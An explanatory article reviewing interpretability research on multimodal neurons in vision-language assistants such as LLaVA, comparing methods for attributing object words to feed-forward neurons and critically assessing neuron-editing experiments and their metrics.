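# Editing multimodal neurons to change the image descriptions of vision-language assistants

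## What lies between the picture and the word?

A vision-language assistant is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. LLaVA, a widely studied open assistant, describes a photograph of a white cat asleep in a tree as "a white cat sleeping in a tree". Some hidden units in its language model make the word "cat" more likely to appear in that description, and anyone who has the model's weights can look for those units and alter them. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, and LLaVA then described the same photograph as "a white monkey sleeping in a tree".

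The paper proposes editing neurons to remove sensitive words from captions and to correct hallucinations, which are mentions of things the picture does not contain. The method is attractive because it changes a small portion of the weights and the model needs no retraining. The worked examples in the body of the paper swap harmless nouns (dog for mouse, bird for horse), so the more useful applications are still mostly a proposal. Other researchers alter units to learn what causes a word to appear. If switching a unit off makes "cat" disappear, the unit was helping to cause the word.

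### From the photograph to image tokens

The photograph first passes through the image encoder, a neural network that cuts it into a grid of square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. LLaVA uses CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP's vectors do not fit the input of a language model, so a second component, the projector, converts them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes the original LLaVA, in which the projector is one trained matrix. Multiplying a patch vector by this matrix gives a vector of the same length as the vectors that stand for words.

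The converted vectors are called image tokens, which is a little misleading. A text token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces, and the model looks up its vector in a table. An image token has no vocabulary entry, and its vector can fall anywhere in the space between the word vectors. The language model still receives the image tokens as if they were the start of a text, followed by the user's question.

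Information about the cat stays mostly in the tokens for the patches that the cat covers. Blanking out an object's tokens and their neighbours hurt LLaVA 1.5's ability to identify the object more than blanking out a similar number of random tokens, according to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024).

Newer assistants keep the three parts but connect them in more complicated ways. The model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into a single image token and also feeds features from several depths of the encoder directly into layers of the language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models still use a pretrained encoder, though some recent recipes train the encoder from scratch along with the language model or do without one. The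 main neuron-editing experiments used the older, simpler layout.

### From image tokens to "cat"

The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that all have the same structure. At every position in the input, whether it holds an image token or a piece of text, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts out as the token's own vector, and each layer adds to it twice:

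new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention gathers information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* that attention is the only part of the model that carries information from one position to another. Any information from the picture that influences the word "cat" must therefore have passed through attention at some point.

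Zhang and colleagues used this fact to trace the route. They blocked attention between chosen groups of positions in four LLaVA models, a few layers at a time, and measured how much this degraded the predicted answer. In the lower layers, general information about the image moved into the question's tokens. In the middle layers, information about the relevant objects followed. In the higher layers, the combined information reached the last position. Their tests used short answers to questions, so the route may differ in detail for a word in the middle of a caption.

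The last position matters because the model computes the next word there. After the final layer, it multiplies the state at that position by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each word piece in the vocabulary. This gives every word piece a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If "cat" has the highest score, the model outputs "cat", appends it to the text and runs again to get the next word.

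### What one neuron adds

The neurons in question are in the feed-forward layers. Each of these layers has two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. The first matrix compares the incoming state with a set of patterns, one for each neuron, and the function turns each match into a number, the neuron's activation. The second matrix holds one vector for each neuron, its output vector. The layer multiplies every output vector by its activation and adds up the results:

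feed-forward output = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*w*ₙ

The activations (*a*) change with every input, while the output vectors (*w*) stay fixed once training ends. GPT-J, a text-only language model with six billion parameters, has 16,384 neurons in each of its 28 layers, or about 459,000 in all.

A neuron's output vector is added to the residual stream, and the unembedding multiplies the stream to score each word, so the neuron's direct contribution to any word's score is easy to calculate. If *u* is the row of the unembedding for "cat", the neuron directly adds *a* × (*u* · *w*) to the score of "cat", where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing. Repeating this for every row ranks the whole vocabulary. A larger positive activation scales the contributions without changing their order, so the ranking is the same for every picture that activates the neuron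 positively. The words at the top of the ranking are the ones the neuron promotes.

Unit 9058 in layer 12 of GPT-J raises the scores of words such as "swimming", "fishes" and "water". In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-J to an image encoder and found that the same unit was most active on parts of pictures that show water. A multimodal neuron is a neuron in the language model that, like this one, responds to a visual concept and raises the scores of related words. To find the few that matter for one caption, researchers give each neuron an attribution score.

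The word-list reading comes from work on text alone. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested it on a 16-layer language model. For each neuron, they found the passage of training text that activated it most strongly, then checked whether the next word in that passage was also the top word of the neuron's output vector. In the first ten layers, the two words almost never matched. From layer 11 upwards, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

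The lists are imperfect evidence of a neuron's effect on the caption. The calculation treats the early layers as if they used the same vector format as the final one, an assumption that Geva and colleagues call naive. It also leaves out everything that later layers do with a neuron's contribution before it reaches the unembedding. Many neurons also act at once. A typical input activated hundreds of them per layer in Geva's model, and in at least 68% of cases the whole layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron in it. The list for a "cat" neuron therefore shows which words the neuron favours, but only an intervention can show whether it decides the caption.

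### The other multimodal neurons

The term "multimodal neuron" already had a different meaning. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) used it for units inside CLIP, the image encoder. Their best-known example responds to images of a spider, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. They took the name from neuroscience, where researchers had found cells in the human brain that respond to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

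The CLIP units are multimodal in their inputs, because both a picture of a thing and a picture of its name activate them. They do not produce text, but they influence how CLIP classifies an image. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the work for general readers, describes a "finance" neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Forcing this neuron to fire made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

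The neurons that Schwettmann and Pan study are in the language model, after the projector, and their output vectors promote words. An assistant built on CLIP could also have multimodal neurons in its image encoder, so the language model's neurons may only pass on a link between image and word that the encoder learned from captions. Ruling this out requires an encoder trained without captions.

### Where the picture turns into a word

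Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, had built such a model. Its encoder, BEIT, learned by predicting hidden sections of images, with no text or labels. Its language model, GPT-J, had learned from text alone. Merullo and colleagues froze both and trained only one matrix to connect them, using a captioning task. The matrix turns 196 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each into 196 image tokens of 4,096 numbers each. The resulting model can caption pictures, but it often gets an object's exact category wrong even when it describes the general appearance correctly.

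The matrix might itself turn the picture into words, by placing patches that show a cat right next to the vector for "cat". GPT-J could then process the image tokens like ordinary text. Schwettmann and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of photographs with human descriptions. They replaced each image token with the five vocabulary entries nearest to it, then scored those words against the picture with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well a text matches an image. For comparison, they put random vectors through the same procedure.

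The decoded image tokens scored 19.17 and the random vectors 19.22, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nouns from the human descriptions scored 27.89, and the model's own captions scored 23.62. Image tokens and random vectors also showed no gap on a second measure, which compares the decoded words with the human descriptions. Because the captions fit the pictures but the decoded inputs do not, Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the translation from image to word happens inside GPT-J.

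The conclusion rests on one model and on a narrow test of readability, which can only find image tokens close to a single vocabulary entry. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) used a broader test. They ran about three million short image descriptions through a language model, stored the words' vectors at various layers, and looked for each image token's nearest neighbours among those vectors. Averaged over 15 assistants and all layers, 68% of image tokens had a sensible reading with this method, against 32% with the plain vocabulary. The result held at the first layer, and also for an encoder trained without text and for a projector consisting of one matrix.

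Krojer and colleagues used a lenient standard. GPT-5 judged the tokens, and a token passed if just one of its five nearest words related to the patch or to something elsewhere in the picture. A gap of that size is still hard to attribute to leniency, because the vocabulary comparison used the same judge and rule. They did not test the BEIT and GPT-J pair, or whether these readings affect a model's output.

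The nearest neighbours of the early image tokens came mostly from the middle of the language model, often around layers 8 to 16, where a word's vector already reflects its context. This makes the two findings compatible. The projector seems to deliver something like the meaning that the language model's middle layers would have computed from a description of the picture. The language model still has to turn that meaning into a particular word piece, and its feed-forward neurons are a reasonable place to look for that step.

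Evidence from wrong answers also points to the same part of the model. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to detect whether, when an assistant answered wrongly, the evidence for a correct answer was present at the image tokens. They estimate that it was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors on questions about an object's colour, material or shape, with a conservative lower bound of 77.5%. If that is right, most of these errors arise after the visual information has reached the language model.

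### Changing a neuron and judging the change

Researchers intervene on a neuron in three ways. In ablation, they set its activation to zero, so that its output vector adds nothing, and see what happens to the caption. They can also add random noise to the output vector, which scrambles the neuron's word list. In a targeted edit, they calculate a change to the output vector that raises the score of a chosen word, such as "monkey", above that of "cat".

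Ablation can be confined to a single run of the model. A targeted edit alters stored weights, so it acts on every later input that activates the neuron, including text with no picture at all. One photograph that comes out as intended is therefore weak evidence of a good edit. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*, took three criteria from earlier work on text-only models and adapted them to models that accept images:

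- **Reliability** is the share of edits that produce the intended output on the input they were made for. The photograph of the white cat now yields "monkey".
- **Generality** is the share of edits that also hold when the question has different wording or the picture is another one of the same thing. Cheng and colleagues generated the new wordings with a language model and the new pictures with an image generator.
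- **Locality** is how far outputs on unrelated inputs stay as they were before the edit. A photograph of a bus should get its old caption, and a history question without a picture should get its old answer.

*ComprehendEdit* (2024) points out that locality measures whether outputs stay the same, not whether they are correct. If the model called a bus a lorry before the edit and still does afterwards, the edit gets a perfect locality score.

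There is also a trade-off between generality and locality, and someone has to decide which inputs count as related to an edit. *BalancEdit* (2025) treats that decision as part of the editing problem. For object words, the answer depends on the purpose of the edit. A company removing an offensive word from its captions wants it gone for every picture, but someone correcting a single misidentified animal would not want the assistant to start calling all cats monkeys, even though that edit would score very well for generality on the usual definition.

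## How are the neurons behind an object word found?

The most reliable way to find the neurons behind "cat" would be to switch off each neuron in turn and measure how far the logit of "cat" falls. For GPT-J, that would take about 459,000 runs of the model for one word of one caption. Researchers instead use attribution scores, which estimate every neuron's contribution from one or a few runs, so they need to intervene only on the highest-scoring neurons. The scores use different approximations, and one reasonable score can pick neurons in the early layers while another picks neurons in the late layers of the same model.

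### Activation times gradient

Schwettmann and colleagues score neurons at the image tokens. They give GPT-J the 196 image tokens followed by the words "A picture of" and let it write a caption, always taking the most probable word piece. They then pick the first noun in the caption, because few generated words come before it to influence it. For every neuron and every image token, they calculate:

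score = *z* × (∂*y*/∂*z*)

Here *z* is the neuron's value at that image token and *y* is the logit of the noun. The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes when *z* changes slightly. A neuron with a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.05 scores 0.1. The score is high when the neuron is strongly active and the logit is sensitive to it.

The score is meant to approximate the effect of ablating the neuron. *z* is the neuron's value just before the layer's non-linear function, but that function turns zero into zero, so setting *z* to zero also makes the neuron's output zero. If the gradient stayed constant as *z* went to zero, the score would equal the resulting fall in the logit. In a deep network the gradient usually changes along the way, and Schwettmann and colleagues call the score a rough heuristic. Its great advantage is that it takes little compute, because one backward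 pass gives the gradients for all neurons at once.

The raw rankings contain some odd results. Schwettmann's *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* lists the 20 highest scores for each of seven pictures. For one picture, where the top neurons promote words such as "driver", "traffic" and "automobile", 19 of the 20 scores come from a single image token. Unit 15864 in layer 9 appears in five of the seven lists, although the top entries it promotes are "lihood", a piece of programming syntax and "Advertisements". For some analyses, the researchers therefore keep only neurons whose top ten entries include at least seven English words of three or more letters, which removes about half of the high-scoring neurons.

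### The direct contribution

Pan and colleagues wanted a score that needs no gradients, which are costly to compute in a large model. They work at the last position, where the final state is the initial vector plus everything the layers have added. The dot product of a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so the logit of "cat" splits into separate terms:

logit of "cat" = *u* · (initial vector) + *u* · (all attention outputs) + the sum of *a* × (*u* · *w*) over all neurons in all layers

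Here *u* is again the unembedding's row for "cat", *a* is a neuron's activation, and *w* is its output vector. Pan's attribution score for a neuron is that neuron's term in the last part, its direct contribution *a* × (*u* · *w*).

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, the row for "cat" is (1, 0) and the row for "monkey" is (0, 1). A neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of (0.4, 0.1) adds 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the logit of "cat" and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to the logit of "monkey". Both logits rise, but the logit of "cat" rises by 0.6 more.

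Pan and colleagues calculated these scores for 1,000 captioned photographs from Flickr in three assistants: LLaVA, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. They asked each model to describe the image in a few words, used a language parser to pick out the nouns in the answer, and ranked all the model's neurons for each noun. They took the top-ranked neurons as the multimodal neurons for that noun.

The score leaves out three things:

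- **Attention.** Pan and colleagues set the attention terms aside. The ranking of neurons is unaffected, but it doesn't reveal how much of the logit the neurons account for. If attention outputs supply most of the score for "cat", even the top neuron may matter little.
- **Layer normalisation.** The model rescales the final state before it reaches the unembedding, so the sum above is only approximately right. Dividing the whole state by one number does not change the order of the neurons. The rescaling also multiplies each entry by its own learned weight, however, and that can change the order.
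- **Indirect effects.** Later layers read what a neuron writes and react to it. Suppose the toy neuron's output leads later layers to add another 0.6 to "cat". Ablating the neuron would then lower the logit by 1.4, but its direct score would still be 0.8.

Both methods also have trouble with nouns that consist of several word pieces, because they score only the first piece. Pan's appendix gives examples from LLaVA. The top neuron for "toy" promotes "to" in various spellings, and the second and third neurons for "greenhouse" promote colour words such as "red", "green" and "yellow". These neurons do raise the score of the next word piece, but the "toy" neuron would be the wrong one to edit to remove toys from captions.

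### Early layers or late layers?

Most of the top neurons Schwettmann found lie between layers 5 and 10 of GPT-J's 28 layers, while those Pan found lie mostly in the upper layers of all three assistants. The researchers used different models and measured at different positions, so the two results could be about different things.

Running both methods on one model removes part of that doubt. Pan and colleagues did this for comparison, using each neuron's highest gradient score over all image tokens. For a photograph of a church, their own method's top three neurons in LLaVA were in layers 31, 34 and 39 of 40, while the gradient method's were in layers 24, 9 and 20. That is only one picture, but a broader comparison found a similar pattern. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (Sato and Takagi, 2025) calculated both scores at the image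 tokens of the assistant MiniGPT-4 for 90 pictures. The gradient method's neurons were mostly in the earlier layers, and the direct method's were heavily concentrated in the final layer. Because the model and positions were the same, the difference has to come from the formulas.

Much of it follows from the fact that only attention carries information between positions. A neuron active at an image token therefore makes no direct contribution to "cat", which the model computes at the last position. The two methods measure separate parts of a neuron's influence, with Schwettmann's score at an image token covering only indirect effects and Pan's score at the last position covering only the direct effect.

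Each score therefore favors certain layers. In the final layer, no attention follows the feed-forward layer, so the gradient at an image token is exactly zero and the method can never choose those neurons. Neurons in early layers can affect the output through many later attention layers. The direct score instead favors upper layers, because it is higher for neurons whose output vectors resemble a row of the unembedding, and Geva and colleagues found this resemblance mainly in upper layers.

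Using gradients is not in itself the cause. If the toy neuron were in the final layer and active at the last position, the gradient of the "cat" logit with respect to its activation would be 0.4, ignoring normalisation. Activation times gradient would then be 0.8, the same as the direct score.

The two sets of neurons are plausibly two stages of one process, but this is unproven. Early neurons would add information about the cat at the image tokens, attention would move it, and late neurons would turn it into a word at the last position. This fits the route that Zhang and colleagues traced by blocking attention. None of these papers reports a direct test, which would be to silence the early neurons at the image tokens and see whether the late neurons at the last position become less active.

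### Neurons for words and neurons for generated pictures

Some models can generate images as well as text. GILL, for example, combines the CLIP image encoder, a language model called OPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion, which generates images from the language model's final state. *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Fang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called NAM for such models. NAM searches separately for T-neurons, which matter when the model writes "dog", and I-neurons, which matter when it generates an image of a dog.

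For text, NAM starts from the direct score but counts it only for the word that the neuron promotes most. The toy neuron would keep its 0.8 for "cat" and get zero for "monkey". Because the direct score misses indirect effects, Fang and colleagues use the neuron's activation as a rough substitute for them. They apply one softmax to the direct scores of all neurons and another to the activations, then give each neuron the larger of its two results.

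The substitute is crude because a neuron's activation at a given position is the same for every word. Activation therefore cannot distinguish the neurons behind "dog" from those behind "lawn", and a neuron can score high for both just because it is very active.

For pictures, there is no word to match against, so NAM has to work back from the pixels:

1. GILL draws a dog. A segmentation model, EVA02, marks the part of the picture that shows the dog, so that the lawn around it does not count.
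2. A tool for interpreting image generators estimates how much each entry of the language model's final state influenced the marked pixels. Fang and colleagues scale these estimates to between 0 and 1.
3. They multiply each neuron's output vector by its activation, weight every entry by its estimated influence, and add up the results. The neuron's activation then enters in the same way as for text.

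If the two entries of the toy state had weights of 0.9 and 0.2, the toy neuron would score 2 × (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.76 before the activation is included. All the weights are positive, so they show that an entry matters but not whether raising it makes the picture more or less like a dog. Fang and colleagues present NAM as a way to avoid gradients, but it avoids them only in the language model. The tool in step 2 uses gradients in the image generator.

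GILL was shown 1,000 COCO photographs and asked for a similar picture each time. Both T-neurons and I-neurons were mostly in the middle and upper layers, and the two sets overlapped only in part. For a picture of a girl riding a horse, one neuron in layer 23 ranked first in both sets, but for a dog and for a ship the top T-neuron and top I-neuron differed. If these findings are right, removing the word "dog" from a model's text might not stop it from drawing dogs.

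The paper compares NAM with six older scores:

- the activation alone;
- the direct score;
- the gradient alone;
- activation times gradient;
- a version that averages the gradient as the activation rises from zero to its actual value;
- the change in the output when noise disturbs the neuron.

When GILL handled the same concept ten times, NAM found the same neurons more consistently than these baselines did, by an average of 16.83%. The words linked to NAM's neurons also matched the pictures much better than the words from the gradient methods, but hardly better than the words from activation alone. When T-neurons were compared with the input picture, the CLIPScore was 0.562 for NAM and 0.556 for activation alone, each with a reported spread of about 0.05.

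Some of the baselines were weaker than they needed to be. To save computation, Fang and colleagues added noise to many neurons at once and divided the change in the output equally among them. Neurons in the same group therefore get the same score whatever their individual effects, so the poor result is little evidence of how well testing neurons one at a time would work. The gradient baseline for pictures also lacks the weighting towards the dog's pixels that NAM gets from its first two steps.

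Fang and colleagues then used the I-neurons to edit generated pictures. They recorded the language model's final state for a dog and for a cat, and calculated changes to the I-neurons' output vectors that would move the dog state to the cat state. A penalty kept the changes small. They did the same with the neurons that the other methods had chosen and compared the sizes of the changes, because well-chosen neurons should need smaller ones.

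| Edit | Change needed with NAM | Smallest change with an older score | NAM smaller by |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy to girl | 0.350 | 0.362 (direct score) | 3.3% |
| dog to cat | 0.255 | 0.259 (activation) | 1.5% |
| cantaloupe to apple | 0.316 | 0.324 (direct score) | 2.5% |

According to the paper's text, NAM's changes are nearly 15% below the best baseline's, but none of the table's three rows supports this. The text also reports an average reduction of 40.2% against all the baselines, while the printed values give about 29%. The results cover three pairs of concepts, and the table does not include a success rate. NAM's I-neurons may be slightly better places to edit than those the direct score finds, but the evidence is weak.

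### Following the attention heads

HONES, the method introduced in *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026), deals with indirect effects more carefully by combining the direct score with tests on attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. It first replaces the output of one head at a time with the average output of the other heads in the layer and measures how much the model's performance falls. It then keeps the heads that the task depends on most, 30 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 25 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

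HONES then calculates every neuron's direct score twice, once in the normal model and once with an important head disrupted. The neuron's importance is the drop in its score, averaged over examples and over the important heads. If disrupting a head lowered the toy neuron's contribution to "cat" from 0.8 to 0.3, the neuron would get 0.5 for that head. If its contribution stayed at 0.8, it would get 0. Neurons that depend on information from the important heads therefore get higher importance.

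Wang, Hu and Jiang tested this by masking the top 1% of neurons and measuring the relative fall in accuracy on questions about pictures:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| A gradient method, QRNCA | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| HONES without the attention heads | 10.2% | 11.0% |
| HONES | 27.3% | 36.5% |

Most of the gain comes from the attention heads. Masking the same number of random neurons lowered performance by only 0.85% in LLaVA and 2.45% in Qwen. In captioning, masking HONES's neurons lowered BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human descriptions, by 19.8% in LLaVA and 24.8% in Qwen.

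These results are a reason to be cautious about the direct score. They come from Qwen2.5-VL, which is newer than the models Pan used but a generation older than Qwen3-VL. However, HONES looks for neurons that matter to a whole task. For captions, it scores neurons against a weighted average of all the words in the human description, with rarer words counting for more. The top 1% of neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B is about 3,500, far too many to be the neurons for one object. The formula could take "cat" alone as its target, with heads chosen for their effect on that word. But the experiments do not test single words, so they do not show whether HONES would also beat the direct score at finding a few neurons for "cat".

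### Comparing pictures with and without the object

Another approach is to remove the cat from the picture and see which neurons become less active. Sato and Takagi combine this comparison with the gradient score in a method they call two-stage filtering.

The method starts with a COCO photograph and makes a copy in which the object's region is filled in with its surroundings, a technique called inpainting. MiniGPT-4 then processes both versions. The first stage keeps the neurons whose activation at one or more image tokens is higher for the original than for the copy by more than a threshold. Some of these neurons may respond to something else that the inpainting changed, such as an edge or a shadow. The second stage therefore calculates each neuron's activation times gradient for the object's name and keeps only the neurons above a second threshold. The remaining neurons are mostly in the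 middle and later layers.

The test covered 30 kinds of object, with three photographs of each. Sato and Takagi added strong random noise to the chosen neurons' activations at every image token and had the model write new captions. They did the same to an equal number of neurons from Schwettmann's and Pan's rankings, both calculated at the image tokens. Suppression is the share of captions that no longer named the object. Retention is the share of captions for pictures of other objects that still named those objects.

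| Method | Suppression | Retention | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage filtering | 0.771 | 0.696 | 0.734 |
| Schwettmann's gradient score | 0.746 | 0.374 | 0.560 |
| Pan's direct score | 0.372 | 0.735 | 0.554 |

The gradient score suppresses the object nearly as often as two-stage filtering, but it damages other captions much more. The suppression rate alone can also be misleading, because a ruined caption counts as a success. When noise was added to the neurons the gradient score chose for "bear", MiniGPT-4 described the bear with a long string of the letter R. With noise on the neurons chosen by two-stage filtering, it wrote a readable but wrong caption about a large, dark-haired man standing on a rock.

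The comparison is unfair to Pan's method. Most of the neurons it selected in this experiment were in the final layer, where noise added at an image token cannot affect the caption because no later attention layer can carry it to other positions. Low suppression was therefore almost guaranteed. Pan and colleagues designed their score for the last position, and this experiment added no noise to the neurons there.

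Two-stage filtering also needs a good deal of manual work, because Sato and Takagi set both thresholds by hand for each sample. In the examples they list, the activation threshold ranges from 0.8 to 2.5, and the gradient threshold for one aeroplane is zero. The method also works only if the original caption names the object, the caption for the altered picture does not, and the inpainting removes only that object. These conditions keep the experiment clean, but they exclude the pictures the model describes wrongly, which are the ones someone correcting mistakes would care about.

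### Concepts that need several words or many neurons

Object names like "fire hydrant" are a problem for any score based on one word piece, because they contain more than one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models* by selecting neurons without using the vocabulary. They studied 80 COCO categories in LLaVA-NeXT and Janus-Pro, which can also generate images.

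For each concept, Wang, Zhao and colleagues had Stable Diffusion generate pictures from sentences that mention it. They used the generator's attention to mask the parts of each picture that correspond to the concept's words. Inside the assistant's image encoder, they replaced the masked patches with random noise. The assistant then captioned the picture with and without the noise. LLaVA-NeXT described one picture as "a dog swimming in the water" without the noise and "water with ripples" with it. For each caption, they averaged each neuron's activation over all the generated word pieces, then took the difference between the two averages.

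They kept the 100 neurons with the largest differences for each picture. They then rated each neuron for the concept by multiplying the share of pictures in which it made the top 100 by the size of its differences in those pictures, and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1. These ratings define a fuzzy set, whose members belong to it to different degrees. A neuron might belong strongly to "dog" and weakly to "cat". Keeping the top 20% of ratings left an average of 601 neurons per concept in LLaVA-NeXT (0.17% of the neurons studied) and 847 in Janus-Pro (0.26%).

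Averaging over the whole caption can pick up neurons that react to the word "dog" as well as neurons that helped to produce it. Once the model has written "dog", the word becomes part of its input, and neurons that respond to the written word are active for the rest of the sentence. The masked caption never contains the word, so these neurons also show a large difference. Sato and Takagi avoid this problem by measuring at the image tokens, which come before any generated text and are therefore unaffected by it.

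The improvement over the older scores is small. On BERTScore, which here compares a neuron's promoted words with the concept, the new method got 0.560 in LLaVA-NeXT, against 0.549 for the direct score and 0.533 for a gradient score. In Janus-Pro, the three were within 0.007 of each other, and the gradient score was highest on another similarity measure. These results are for concepts that fit in one word piece. For longer concepts, where the method should be most useful, its BERTScores were 0.411 and 0.393, and the paper gives no results for the older scores. With 200 generated pictures, finding the neurons for one concept takes about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

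Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tried to improve the assistants' answers to questions about pictures by amplifying the neurons for the objects in the picture, along with a similar set for question words such as "where" and "how many". LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose from 64.51% to 64.74% on one benchmark, COCO-QA, and from 58.85% to 59.06% on another. Janus-Pro gained less than 0.2 points on each. Silencing the selected neurons, fewer than 1% of LLaVA-NeXT's total, had a much larger effect, cutting its performance on COCO-QA by about 10%. Silencing as many random neurons changed almost nothing. The selected neurons matter as a group, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the object neurons from those of the question-word neurons, or identify which of the hundreds are responsible.

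## Do these neurons stand for the object or for the word?

A neuron with a high attribution score for "cat" might represent the animal, or it might only help to produce the letters c-a-t. If it represents the animal, editing it should also affect "kitten" and the German "Katze", whereas editing a neuron for the letters could affect "catalogue" and neither of those words.

Schwettmann et al. and Pan et al. both looked for signs of meaning in the neurons they studied before altering any. Their results look encouraging, but some of the tests were almost certain to give a positive result.

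### Are the neurons active on the object?

In Schwettmann's model, a neuron has one activation for each of the 196 image tokens, which form a 14-by-14 grid. The researchers enlarged this grid to the size of the picture, kept the area where the activation was above the 95th percentile, and compared that area with COCO's outline of the object. They measured the match by intersection over union, the area the two shapes share divided by the total area they cover, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. In all 12 object categories they tried, the top neurons matched the outline better than random neurons from the same layers.

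The matches are often loose. In eight example pictures in the *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, the scores of single neurons range from 0.06 to 0.68. The method may cause some of the low scores. If the threshold applies to each picture separately, the highlighted area is always 5% of the picture, so a neuron can't score above 0.1 for an object that fills half the picture.

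A neuron can also be active in the right place and promote the wrong words. For one picture in the supplement, the five highest-scoring neurons all get their scores from the same image token, but they promote words for young animals, birds, aircraft, boats and insects. Pan and colleagues published similar heatmaps for LLaVA only as examples and did not measure the overlap.

Another experiment tested whether the neurons are active only for certain kinds of picture. Schwettmann and colleagues chose ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by category. For each class, they took the 20 neurons that most often ranked near the top in 200 pictures, then measured their activation on new pictures from all ten classes. The neurons were most active on their own class. This addresses the concern that the method picked neurons that are highly active on every picture, which was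 possible because activation is one of the two factors in the gradient score. The experiment doesn't show that a "cat" neuron is more active on cats than on foxes, since the classes were deliberately diverse.

The ImageNet test covers only the half of the top-scoring neurons whose word lists are mostly English. The words these neurons promote fit the pictures, with an average CLIPScore of 23.43, compared with 21.74 when the researchers paired neurons with the wrong pictures. The model's own captions scored only slightly higher than the neurons. The neurons' average uses the best match for each picture, however, so a typical neuron fits less well. Unlike Pan's selection method, the gradient score makes no direct use of a neuron's word list, so it did not guarantee the fit.

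### Do the same neurons return in other pictures?

Pan's direct score is likely to rank neurons high for "church" if they strongly promote that word, so finding it in their lists is unsurprising. In LLaVA, the lists scored 0.794 for similarity to the noun on BERTScore, against 0.652 for neurons chosen by the gradient method, but some of that advantage comes from how the direct score selects neurons.

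A better test is whether the same neurons rank highest for a noun when the picture changes. Pan and colleagues shuffled the image tokens before the language model received them, then ranked the neurons again. The top neurons changed less under the direct score than under the gradient score. In one case, LLaVA wrote the same caption as before, about a flowering tree near a dirt road and a fence, and the top four neurons for "tree" were the same.

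Shuffling the tokens is less disruptive than shuffling the photograph, because the image encoder had already processed the intact picture. Every token still carried information about its own patch and possibly its surroundings. The comparison also counted only nouns that appeared in both captions, so if shuffling made the model stop mentioning the fence, the neurons for "fence" were excluded.

Pan and colleagues also compared different pictures of the same thing. For each of 12 common nouns, they took five pictures, listed the top 100 neurons for each picture and counted the neurons on all five lists. These shared neurons made up over 20% of each list in LLaVA and mostly over 40% in InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. With the gradient score, they mainly made up under 10% in LLaVA, under 30% in InstructBLIP and under 20% in mPLUG-Owl2.

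Chance can't explain this overlap, because LLaVA has more than half a million neurons and five random lists of 100 would almost never share even one. The test is also strict, because a neuron counts only if it appears in all five lists.

But the word alone could explain much of this overlap. A neuron's match with "cat" is the same for every picture, so neurons that favor the word tend to rank higher in all five rankings, whatever the pictures have in common. The gradient score has no such fixed factor, which may explain part of its lower overlap. A useful control would have been five cat pictures for which the model wrote "kitten" or "pet" instead. If the neurons represent the animal, many of them should still be active.

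Two unrelated pictures in Pan's appendix come close to the opposite control, in which the objects differ but the spelling is similar. One shows the fence, and the other shows men celebrating with raised fists. In LLaVA, "fence" and "fists" share three of their four top neurons. The score uses only a noun's first word piece, which is probably "f" for both. One of the shared neurons, unit 212 in layer 39, is also among the top neurons for "dirt" and "toy". The tokens it promotes most include the digit 1, a hyphen, a line break and an opening bracket.

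### Why the specificity score could hardly fail

Pan and colleagues also report a specificity score, meant to show that the neurons contribute to some words and not to others. They took the top neuron for each picture and averaged its direct scores for related words and for random words from the vocabulary. With one word per neuron, the results were:

| Assistant | Related word | Random word |
|---|---|---|
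| LLaVA | 3.549 | 0.018 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.504 | 0.005 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 1.949 | 0.002 |

The gaps are huge, but "related" here means the words that best match the neuron's own output vector. Suppose the match is 0.9 for the top word and 0.01 for a random one. An activation of 2 gives scores of 1.8 and 0.02, and an activation of 0.5 gives 0.45 and 0.005. The ratio is 90 in both cases because the activation, the only part of the score that depends on the picture, cancels out.

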